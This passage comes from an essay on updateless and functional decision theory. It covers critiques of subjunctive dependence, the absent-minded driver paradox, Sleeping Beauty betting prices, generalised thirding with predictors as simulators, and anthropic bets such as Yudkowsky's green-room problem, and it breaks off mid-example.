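The two programs produce the same actual outcome and differ only in what would happen if S returned something else. An agent who used the critic's program would take both boxes. The critic thought Dai's program was the right one but wanted to know why. If a theorist must know which things depend on the decision before writing the program, the theory assumes what it was supposed to determine.

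Another participant replied that the world program is part of the problem, so if two programs give different payoffs for the same output, the problem was underspecified. On this view, the critic had described a predictor who studies somebody else. The critic answered that the physical facts were completely specified, and that the main task of a decision theory is to determine what depends on a decision. The critic seems right, since causal and evidential theorists agree about every physical event in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what to suppose when the agent considers two-boxing.

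Dai's own answer was that S is a constant, the actual code of the agent, and not a variable that can take different values in different places. A real AI would give some weight to every possible world program and check which ones call it with its current inputs. In a puzzle, we assume that Omega has already given the agent good evidence about which program it is in.

If S1 is the same code as S, the critic's program contains the agent twice, and the agent can notice this. If S1 is different code that gives the same answers, the agent has to use her mathematical intuition to recognise that the answers match. Dai's reply therefore relies on the mathematical intuition, a subroutine he had left unspecified, to find the agent's instances.

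Drescher raised a similar doubt in 2010, in the discussion of cousin_it's post. The case involved a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. Its prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense that UDT then used. Drescher asked whether this was the right sense of dependence, and wrote that "the fact that UDT itself says so is insufficient reason to agree." Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's sense of dependence might be strong enough to settle this case too.

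### Subjunctive dependence

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have no common cause.

Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies the output of a calculator in Paris would have written something different if the output had been different. Mere correlation doesn't qualify. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

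Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the contrast with CDT using types and tokens. The word "banana" has three tokens of the letter type "a". A CDT agent supposes a change in one token, her own present act, whereas an FDT agent supposes a change in the type, and so in every token. The predictor doesn't have to run the agent's code, because a mental model or a page of notes can represent the function well enough. The gene in the smoking lesion problem represents nothing about the agent's reasoning, so FDT lets her smoke.

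If the predictor's model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but doesn't vanish. A cosmic ray might hit one of the calculators, but seeing 7336 on the first still makes you fairly sure of what the second will show. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a complete version of FDT will need a theory of algorithmic similarity, but they don't think the classic problems require one.

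In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that it is needed even there, because a predictor can be fairly reliable without modelling the agent's reasoning at all. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. FDT would most naturally treat these as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing.

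Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their reason for holding the theory, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. Demski's suggestion is better than MacAskill allows, because a predictor who looks only at nationality, or only at age and sex, would make the same prediction whichever theory the agent followed.

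### Two calculators

MacAskill's deeper objection is that nothing physical settles which function a system computes. A foreign calculator might work just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. For 34 + 42 it would show −76.

If the minus sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and returns the negative of the result, so it computes a different function from ours. But people there may use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the two calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and people's interpretations of them, with no further fact about which description is correct.

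The same would hold for the predictor's simulation. Under one interpretation of its symbols, the simulation runs the agent's decision function and she should one-box, but under another it runs something else and she should two-box. FDT would then give no definite advice even when the predictor copies her exactly.

Some commenters reply that the foreign calculator depends on addition whatever its sign means. If 2 + 2 somehow came to 5, ours would show 5 and the foreign one −5. One of them asked why we shouldn't say that our calculator depends on the negative sum, and was told that the direction doesn't matter because each display determines the other. This reply handles the problem of notation well. Suppose a predictor writes "two" in a notebook whenever she expects one-boxing. The agent has no reason to care about the notebook. The agent cares whether the million is in the box, and that matches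 the agent's choice however anyone reads the notes.

However, the reply relies on what would vary together instead of on sameness of function. To use it, we have to know how two calculators would behave if arithmetic were different. Supposing that arithmetic is different is the same sort of impossible supposition that an agent makes when she considers an output her program won't return.

One could also look for a theory of which physical processes carry out which computations. MacAskill considers this the best response, but worries that such theories imply too many computations. Under most of them, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping links its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there can be a great many mappings. If one mapping happened to match some part of the US economy to the agent's decision process, she would have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice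 of boxes. A workable theory would have to exclude such mappings.

Demski responds that other theories have similar problems, and FDT only makes them explicit. EDT, for example, has serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. This is true, but it doesn't help much against a causal theorist, who can recommend two-boxing without knowing what the predictor computed because she treats the prediction as fixed.

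### Degrees of similarity

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. He starts with a simple physical process that influences both what people choose and whether there is money in the opaque box, without predicting anything. He then makes the process more complicated, step by step, until it is a full predictor. At some point a tiny change in its structure would switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one. He finds this implausible, and it does look bad if a process either runs the agent's function or doesn't.

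UDT has an answer available here, because its mathematical intuition assigns probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability k to the hypothesis that the contents of the box follow her output exactly, and otherwise takes them to be independent of it. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

1,000,000k − 1,000

If k rises smoothly as the process becomes more like a predictor, so does the value of one-boxing. The recommendation still switches at k = 0.001, but the two options are worth the same there, so an agent near that threshold loses little by choosing the wrong one. With a yes-or-no test, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$1,000 to $999,000.

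Partial similarity between players works the same way. In Dai's prisoner's dilemma, the agent gains 3 by cooperating if her opponent's choice follows hers and loses 3 if it is independent. If she assigns probability k to the first case, her expected gain from cooperating is 6k − 3, so she should cooperate if k is above one half. With the payoffs that Lewis borrowed from Newcomb's problem, a probability of one in a thousand would be enough.

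Using probabilities removes the sharp line, but she still needs a way to determine k. She can't just use how often the two of them make the same choice. In a town where everybody cooperates out of habit, a cooperator agrees with all her neighbours, yet none of them would defect if she did. It is also unclear how much of a program has to match. Two programs may share nearly all their code and differ only in the last line, which turns "cooperate" into "defect". A UDT agent who cooperated because the code was so similar would be making a mistake, since the other program would defect.

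### People who can't read their own code

Dai's algorithm begins with a copy of its own source code. A human has nothing like this and doesn't know what function she computes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a fairly minor problem, because people can often tell when someone is predicting them and can think about what that person will infer. For instance, the woman in the desert can see that the driver is studying her face, and she can know why without a theory of computation.

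People can also learn by experiment. Carlsmith, who borrows the idea from Drescher, imagines practising Newcomb's problem with toy money, as many times as you like. The opaque box is full whenever you one-box and empty whenever you two-box, and the predictor foresees even a last-moment switch. By the time you play for real money, you have good evidence that the contents follow your choice, although you know nothing about your own code or the predictor's.

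Such trials can separate a predictor who models your reasoning from one who knows only that you are Scottish, since the second would be wrong whenever you deliberately did the opposite of what Scots do. But they can also mislead, because a predictor could fail them and still be accurate once real money gives everyone the same reason to think carefully. Carlsmith notes that people playing for toy money may choose arbitrarily, for example by whether a sentence they just made up has an odd number of letters. Omega would need an extraordinarily detailed model to predict such choices.

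Not knowing one's own code also brings back a problem from EDT, because a person can learn from her own choice what kind of person she is. If a gene makes people inclined to smoke, and she isn't sure how inclined she is, then deciding to smoke is some evidence that she has the gene. A human who tries to follow UDT by asking what her output indicates therefore has to separate what depends on her reasoning from what her reasoning merely reveals. The AI in Dai's post doesn't have to do this, at least for facts about its own code, because it has read all of that code and already knows which program it is.

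Copying UDT's conclusions without its procedure carries a further risk. A commenter on LessWrong describes a clever human who meets a machine that has cooperated with several FDT agents. She correctly works out that an FDT agent would cooperate here, so she cooperates. But the machine defects, because it predicted that her procedure of imitating FDT agents would lead her to cooperate whether or not it did. The commenter also doubts that humans can run UDT1.1 at all, because it needs a fixed order for going through the policies.

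Decisions also vary in how much they depend on the particular person making them. Soares observes that someone still torn between CDT and its rivals draws on the arguments she has just heard and on quirks of her personality, so her procedure is largely her own. Someone who has settled on a theory and applies it to a simple problem relies much less on such personal factors, and other people may well be carrying out the same calculation. Schwarz's description of FDT, in which the agent considers what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were A, fits this picture. On that description, the policymaker's students could count as instances of one computation if they all applied the theory correctly to the same facts, though a student who was secretly planning to defect would not be one of them.

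### Does the theory need metaphysics?

Schmied, who proposed commitment theory, argues in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* that the dispute over FDT is really about what exists, and that the participants rarely admit it. In Schmied's example, Omega blackmails an AI system for $100 as soon as someone switches it on, so the system has had no time to commit to anything. Omega is a near-perfect predictor and loses a little by making a threat, so it threatens only those it expects to pay. The system has an obvious reason to want to be one that doesn't get blackmailed, but it is less clear why it should refuse now that the threat has arrived.

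Schmied finds three ways to make sense of refusing blackmail. Perhaps other branches of reality exist, and the system's policy affects how often it gets blackmailed in those. Perhaps refusing makes it the case that the threat was never made, so that the reality in which the system seems to find itself is impossible. Or perhaps the system is the abstract computation, whose result determines what happens in the physical world. All three claims are contentious. Schmied is sympathetic to them, but thinks people resist FDT partly because its defenders leave them unstated.

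In a footnote to the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say they remain agnostic about what sort of things computations are. Yet Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in this tradition, describes the paper as an attempt to get philosophers to think "I am an algorithm" instead of "I am a physical object".

Several readers denied that FDT requires believing in impossible worlds. They said that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also considers acts that can't happen, and no one accuses her of that belief. Likewise, you can use probabilities without believing in parallel universes. On this view, imagining a different output is just a way of scoring options. Schmied replies that it is much stranger to imagine making your own present situation impossible, which a CDT agent never does.

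One reader offered poker as a counterexample, but it is not comparable to blackmail. A poker player's best overall strategy may tell her to fold at random with some hands, and she should fold when the dice come up that way, even if raising would have won more and she will never see her opponent again. In equilibrium, though, folding and raising have the same expected payoff for a player who randomises between them, whereas refusing to pay may ruin a blackmail victim.

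Schmied also considers the idea that a small enough decision function might literally exist in Omega's head, so that the agent could be that function. But the agent has a stream of experience, and a rough model in Omega's head presumably doesn't. To get FDT's answer this way, the agent would have to be unsure whether her own experience is occurring. A defender can reply that she can be certain she is a living person facing a real threat and still choose by a rule that ignores this certainty. Her beliefs would then be sensible, but she would still need a reason to follow the rule.

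The agent could have that reason if the weights in Dai's utility function measure how much she cares about worlds where nobody threatened her, whether or not those worlds exist. Schmied regards this as a formal trick, because people don't really care about things they think are unreal. That may be true of most people, but Dai's algorithm accepts any preferences.

Dai replied to Schmied that his own first post had stated its metaphysics, including Tegmark's multiverse. He agreed that the presentation of FDT had played this down, and said he knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT. He also conceded that the picture has limits. If all possible worlds exist, it is natural for an agent to keep giving weight to the ones she doesn't observe. But she might also have to ignore mathematical facts she has worked out, and it seems to make no sense to say that worlds where those facts are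 false exist as well.

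## Forgetful and copied agents

A UDT agent can choose without knowing where or when she is, because she picks a single policy for all instances of her computation. This turns a question about self-location into a one-player game with imperfect memory. Game theorists were already studying such games in the 1990s, for reasons unrelated to copies.

The game is a tree. At each branching point, either the player or chance acts, and each end point has a payoff. Points the player can't tell apart form an information set, and her strategy must give the same instruction at all of them. An information set plays the same role as an input in Dai's algorithm, since a world program that calls S twice with the same input gets the same output both times.

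The tree doesn't show why the player can't tell two points apart. She may have forgotten what she did earlier. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) mentions that the "player" can also be interpreted as an organisation whose members have the same interests and follow one set of instructions. The player could equally be a program running on two machines.

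### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which has a payoff of 4, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

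No definite instruction gets him home. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1. He does better by randomising at each intersection. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3, compared with 1.25 for a fair coin. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can be strictly better only when the player may pass through the same information set twice in a single run, which they call absentmindedness.

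UDT gives the answer 2/3 directly. In a post called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai wrote a world program that calls S at each intersection the driver reaches, with a fresh random string as input. S averages the payoff over all the possible strings and returns "exit" for a third of them. It never calculates the probability of being at the first intersection. This case also involves no predictor. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, the two decisions are correlated only because the driver's memory is poor.

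Suppose instead that the driver updates on having reached an intersection. He planned to continue with probability 2/3, so over three trips he can expect to pass the first intersection three times and the second twice. That gives a probability of 3/5 that he is now at the first. Suppose he also assumes that whatever p he settles on now will apply at both intersections. From the first intersection, p is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

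(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

The best p is now 1/3, which seems to be worth 9/5, while his plan seems to be worth only 8/5. So he drops the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing that he didn't already expect when he was in the bar.

He can't stop there, because someone who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second intersection less often. He should then be 3/4 confident that he is at the first, so the best p becomes 1/2, which changes his confidence again. Only p = 4/9 stays the same when he recalculates, because it makes him 9/13 confident that he is at the first intersection, and the best p at that confidence is 4/9. But his expected payoff is then 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 1.33 under his original plan.

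A commenter on Dai's post let the driver's confidence vary with p from the start, which gives an expected payoff of (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) and a best p of about 0.53. The same commenter explained that this is wrong because the formula counts a trip through both intersections twice, once for each decision the driver makes, although the trip has only one payoff.

### Controlling one intersection

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They reject the assumption that the driver's present choice fixes what he does at both intersections, and argue that he controls only the one he is at. He also knows that he reasons the same way at both, so he should look for a p that he has no reason to depart from now, given that he uses it at the other intersection. This is CDT with credences (degrees of belief) of 3/5 and 2/5.

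Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. The two actions are then worth

Exit now: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5

Continue now: (3/5) × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other p has this property. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection, continuing now is better than exiting by

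(4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

He would then want to continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above.

In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) finds this unsatisfying. A driver who is sure that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection is indifferent between all his options at this one. He must expect to be just as indifferent at the other, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he uses 2/3 there. This objection seems right, because Aumann and colleagues' calculation shows that the plan is stable once he has it but doesn't explain how he would arrive at it on the road. Schwarz also claims, mistakenly, that the solution fails if the first exit leads to another motel worth 1. The advantage of continuing is then (3 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is zero at q = 1/2, and 1/2 is also the best plan for that road.

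The solution fails when the driver can't randomise. His best plan is then to continue at both intersections and take the motel. But a driver who expects to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting now looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. A driver who expects to exit is certain that he is at the first intersection, where continuing looks worth 4. Neither plan is stable under this reasoning, whereas UDT tells him to continue.

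Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report that Aumann and colleagues did not find this case particularly interesting, and reply that it shows the paradox in full strength. They also doubt that the only sensible assumption is that the driver controls a single intersection. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is also EDT's objection to CDT in the case of the two identical programs.

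They add a line to the driver's program. Each time the program produces an answer, he can type Y to act on it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with probability p* from then on. If the program continues with probability 2/3 and p* is 1/3, he values N at 9/5 and Y at 8/5, even though a driver with a rational program should surely type Y.

UDT rejects always typing N, because that policy is worth only 1. But the driver has some reason to be tempted, since typing N at random a quarter of the time raises his expected payoff to 1.375, above 4/3. Because the replacement stays in place after the first intersection, it gives him a crude memory, and the best policy makes some use of it.

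Another response is to treat the driver as two agents. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that we should describe such problems so that no information set contains two points on the same path. Each agent is equally likely to act first and takes the other's behaviour as given. Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which they behave alike. But Piccione and Rubinstein observe that there is another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve without a label telling him which agent he is, like the numbers in Dai's game with two copies.

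### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Dai put Sleeping Beauty first in his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

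Halfers say the probability of tails is 1/2, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders say it is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for heads, because in a long series of such experiments two thirds of her awakenings would follow tails.

Piccione and Rubinstein's paper contains a game with the same structure and a bet that exploits halfers. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. A halfer thinks the bet is favourable and always accepts. She gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average loss of $0.45.

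UDT can price Beauty's bets without settling who is right. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If a seller offers a ticket at every awakening and settles each one separately, Beauty buys one ticket on heads and two on tails. A policy of always buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. Now suppose that the seller makes the same offer at every awakening but honours only Monday's sale. The policy is then worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should pay up to 1/2. Both prices come from the prior probability of tails, which is one half throughout.

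The price can change even when nothing happens between two offers. In Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two intersections, which he can't tell apart. A ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is worth $25 to him at the start. At an intersection it is worth $33⅓, though he knew all along that he would reach one. If he buys a ticket at every intersection, he holds two on every winning trip but only one on the half of all trips where the car leaves at the first intersection.

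An agent who uses a credence can reach the same prices as UDT only if she combines it with the right decision theory. A CDT agent considers only the ticket she is buying now, while an EDT agent treats her purchase as evidence that she also buys at any other awakening.

| Beauty's method | Highest price if every ticket counts | Highest price if only Monday's counts |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | 2/3 | 1/2 |
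| CDT and thirding | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| CDT and halfing | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| EDT and halfing | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| EDT and thirding | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The EDT thirder overpays because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once when she adds up her tickets. The CDT halfer doesn't count it at all. So we can't tell from a person's betting prices whether she is a halfer unless we also know how she makes decisions.

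Schwarz resolves the driver's paradox by combining EDT with halfing. A halfer gives each complete trip its prior probability and divides that probability among the intersections on the trip. The payoff depends only on the trip, so when the driver averages over the possible trips and intersections, he gets 4p − 3p² again and keeps to his plan. Schwarz concludes that anyone who applies decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. That is good advice for a driver who reasons evidentially, but one who reasons causally should be a thirder.

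### The general result

Generalised thirding extends the thirder's rule to any one-player game. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the player is in situation s, under the policy she follows. Her credence that she is in s now is

P(s) = N(s) / Σ N(s′)

where the sum runs over all the situations she might be in. For the driver with p = 2/3, these numbers are 1 and 2/3, which gives the credences 3/5 and 2/5.

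Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT when the agent has these credences. "Compatible" means that if she expects to follow the policy at every other point, she has no causal reason to depart from it now. Jessica Taylor stated the result for UDT in 2016, under the name CDT+SIA (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is generalised thirding). Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that a policy is compatible if and only if, for every action, the ex ante value changes at a rate of zero or less as the agent begins to shift her policy towards that action.

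The driver's case shows why. If he raises p by a tiny amount, there is a tiny chance at each intersection that he continues where he would have exited. The chance that this happens at both intersections is the square of that tiny chance, so he can ignore it. The change in his policy's value is therefore the sum of the effects of changing one action at a time, each weighted by the probability that he reaches that intersection. CDT with thirding computes this sum and divides it by the number of intersections he expects to reach, which is 1 + p. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, and the CDT driver's advantage from continuing was (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). At the best p the slope is zero, so the CDT driver is indifferent.

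The converse fails because a slope can also be zero at the bottom of a valley. Take the earlier game that pays two instances of one program $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. If each presses button 2 with probability p, each expects

200p² + 100(1 − p)²

UDT sets p to 1. CDT with thirding is compatible with p = 1, but also with p = 0, because pressing button 2 earns nothing if the other instance presses button 1. It is also compatible with p = 1/3, the worst possible policy, where either button is worth about $67.

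An agent who has only CDT and her credences can therefore get stuck at a bad policy. Aumann and colleagues allow for this by saying that an absent-minded agent can coordinate with herself only at the planning stage, before she sets out. A UDT agent doesn't need an earlier planning stage, because she can compare policies at any intersection without knowing which one she is at. Dai wondered why the professionals hadn't proposed that the driver remember the best plan or work it out again. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they remain unsure how to resolve its conflict with what the driver calculates on the road. Dai admitted that a theory that doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection isn't very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

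The positive result also requires the information sets to partition the decision points. This fails if a driver recognises the first intersection when he is there but can't rule it out when he is at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the requirement and constructs a case where the best plan is no longer stable.

### Predictors as simulators

These theorems cover agents with exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the theorems also apply to cases with predictors and imperfect twins, if the agent thinks she might be a simulation inside the predictor.

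Their 75% accurate predictor simulates her half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. She might be real with no simulation, real with a simulation, or simulated, and thirding gives each a probability of 1/3. By her causal calculation, one-boxing is better by

⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

Multiplying this figure by 1.5, the number of instances of herself she expects, gives $499,000, the difference between the ex ante values of one-boxing and two-boxing. A halfer assigns a probability of only 1/4 to being the simulation but still prefers one-boxing, by $249,250.

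The two methods give different answers for very weak predictors. Suppose the predictor simulates her with probability s. A thirder one-boxes if s is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy above 0.5005. Lewis found the same threshold for EDT. A halfer needs an accuracy of about 0.501 to one-box. Between these thresholds, one-boxing is the better policy, but a CDT halfer takes both boxes.

One could also model the 75% predictor as always simulating the agent and then reversing the answer a quarter of the time. Thirding then gives her a probability of 1/2 of being the simulation. One-boxing is better by ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $249,500 per instance, and multiplying by the two expected instances again gives $499,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that the compatible policies do not depend on the choice of simulation model. That is reassuring if the credences are only a means of choosing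 well. But it is hard to regard either 1/3 or 1/2 as the agent's actual chance of being a simulation, since both models describe the same predictor.

Cooper and colleagues generalise copies to dependants, which are parts of the environment whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the dependant takes the corresponding action with probability F(p), where F is its dependence function. An exact copy has F(p) = p, and the 75% predictor has F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

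Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, whatever her twin Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. The experimenters wake Theodora twice, without any memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. At each awakening, she cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

where p is the probability that Dorothea cooperates. Theodora would behave exactly like this if, at each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation. (Each simulation has to care about the real Dorothea's sentence for the argument to work.)

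Three policies are compatible with CDT and these credences. Dorothea can cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is ex ante optimal and worth about 2.19. She can always defect, which is worth 2.08. She can also cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and worth about 1.68.

### Dependence without simulations

Simulations can't produce every dependence function. A predictor that runs the agent's reasoning a fixed number of times sees only the resulting actions, and the probability of any given set of actions is a polynomial in p, so F must be a polynomial too. Even some polynomials are impossible. For example, F(p) = 4p(1 − p) requires the predictor to always fill the box if the agent one-boxes with probability 1/2, and never to fill it if she always two-boxes. The predictor must therefore leave the box empty whenever all its simulations two-box.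 But simulations of an agent who one-boxes with probability 1/2 will sometimes all two-box, so the predictor can't always fill the box for her.

Cooper and colleagues offer two ways around this. If F is continuous, a predictor can approximate it arbitrarily closely by running more simulations. In these approximate problems, the agent has a sequence of compatible policies that approaches the ex ante optimal ones. If F is also differentiable, the agent needs to match F only near the policy she expects to follow, because CDT never considers a wholesale change of policy.

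Their final method, generalised generalised thirding, dispenses with simulations. Suppose the agent shifts her policy π by a small amount ε towards an action a. For each dependant, one looks for a weight ρ and a response τ(a) such that the dependant's policy changes by

ερ(τ(a) − F(π))

plus terms that are negligible when ε is small. The weight measures how strongly the dependant reacts, and the response is the policy it moves towards. The agent's credence that she is in situation s is then

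P(s) = ρ(s)N(s) / Σ ρ(s′)N(s′)

where ρ(s) is the weight of whichever dependant acts in s. If she is that dependant, she assumes that choosing a makes it act according to τ(a).

In a second version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five, and Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations produces a square root exactly. The best policy is to cooperate for certain. One suitable choice of weights is 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice, so Dorothea gives a probability of 4/4.8, or 5/6, to being Theodora. By her causal calculation, cooperating is better by

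(5/6) × 3 × 0.2 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

because if she is Theodora, choosing to cooperate raises the chance of cooperation at both awakenings by 0.2. Whenever the dependence functions have slopes, Cooper and colleagues prove, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT and credences of this kind.

### Jumps and shared randomness

Their theorems don't cover discontinuous dependence functions. Suppose an agent can take $1 or open a chest. If she opens the chest, a guardian gives her $2 if her policy assigned zero probability to opening it, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to always take the $1. But if she expects to follow that policy, she also expects that opening the chest just this once would get her $2, so under CDT she should open it.

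It would help if she could suspect that she is the guardian. But under the best policy she never opens the chest, so the guardian never acts, and her credence that she is the guardian should be zero. Cooper and colleagues prove a general impossibility theorem. They require an agent to take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and to give no credence to situations her policy never produces. For some problems with a jump, no credences that meet these conditions make the best policy compatible with CDT.

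Their theorems also assume that dependants randomise independently each time they act. Suppose the absent-minded driver uses a single coin toss for both intersections. He either exits at the first or continues to the motel, so his expected payoff is just p, and the best p is 1. But at p = 1 thirding makes the two intersections equally likely, so once again exiting looks worth 2 and continuing only 1. UDT handles both the shared coin and the chest because it compares the policies directly.

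### Must the agent be a computation?

The driver's and Beauty's problems don't depend on what kind of thing the agent is. They specify which decisions go together, and the prior supplies the probabilities needed to evaluate each plan. Piccione and Rubinstein worked out the value of every plan without mentioning computations.

In problems with predictors, Cooper and colleagues show how a causal theorist can reach many of UDT's recommendations while still regarding the agent as a single thing in a single place. However, the theorist may have to hold some odd beliefs. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If each is sure which twin she is, CDT tells both to defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent assign some probability to being someone whose observations differ from her own. A twin who sees that her shoes are red may then have to assign a probability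 of one half to being the twin in blue shoes.

With the same method, a causal theorist pays in counterfactual mugging. When Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, she gives probability ½ to being the prediction in the world where it landed heads. Paying is then better by ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, the same difference that UDT finds from the prior. Her credence of ½ plays the same role in this calculation as the prior weight on heads does in UDT, but because Omega never lies, it's difficult to see that credence as an honest estimate of where she is.

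A UDT agent can believe that the coin landed tails and that her shoes are red, and still pay Omega and cooperate with her twin. But she must choose by weights that ignore those beliefs. UDT's approach seems the less strained of the two, because it doesn't require her to doubt what she observes.

Neither approach explains where the dependence functions come from, and Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave this open. UDT's claim that the agent is a computation is meant to explain the dependence, but an evidential theorist would explain it differently. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to one-box. A Scottish evidential theorist may think that the chance of a full box rises with her own probability of one-boxing, while under UDT that chance stays the same. Generalised generalised thirding works equally well with either answer.

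## Caring about copies instead of assigning them probabilities

A causal theorist who follows Cooper and colleagues needs a credence about which instance she is. UDT doesn't use one, but people seem to disagree about such credences when they do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or exists in a particular situation. Dai thinks their disagreement is really about what to value. In *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* (2009), he writes that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems".

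### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky devised a bet that agents who reason this way handle badly. Its coin toss is a binary digit of π that the agent has never looked up. While she sleeps, an experimenter replaces her with 20 copies. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), 18 of them wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. She cares about all the copies equally.

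The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. If they all agree, he does so. The copies together then gain 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and lose 54 − 2 = $52 on tails.

A copy who wakes in a green room and updates thinks that heads is 90% likely, so she values agreeing at

0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60

Before the experiment, the agent would have valued the same policy at

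½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20

She therefore wants her copies to refuse, but they will agree if they update and each counts the whole group's gains and losses. A UDT agent refuses at both times.

The conflict arises even if she cares only about paperclips and not about her copies. Suppose the offer is one extra paperclip on heads in exchange for three fewer on tails. She values it at 0.6 paperclips after seeing a green room and at −1 beforehand.

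Yudkowsky took this as an argument against updating on anthropic evidence. But without such updating, he saw no good way to reject the conclusion that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind with false memories that random fluctuations happen to assemble. A reader replied that a UDT agent would not conclude that she was either a Boltzmann brain or an ordinary one, since her computation runs in both. She could only say that most of the value she can create by deciding well is near the ordinary brains. She would use that judgment where someone else would use a probability of being an ordinary brain.

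### The same bet without copies

Psy-Kosh, another contributor to LessWrong, saw that the problem doesn't need copies. In the best-known version of Psy-Kosh's example, ten people who all want to help a charity sit in separate rooms while someone tosses a coin. On heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider". On tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether she is a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". The charity receives:

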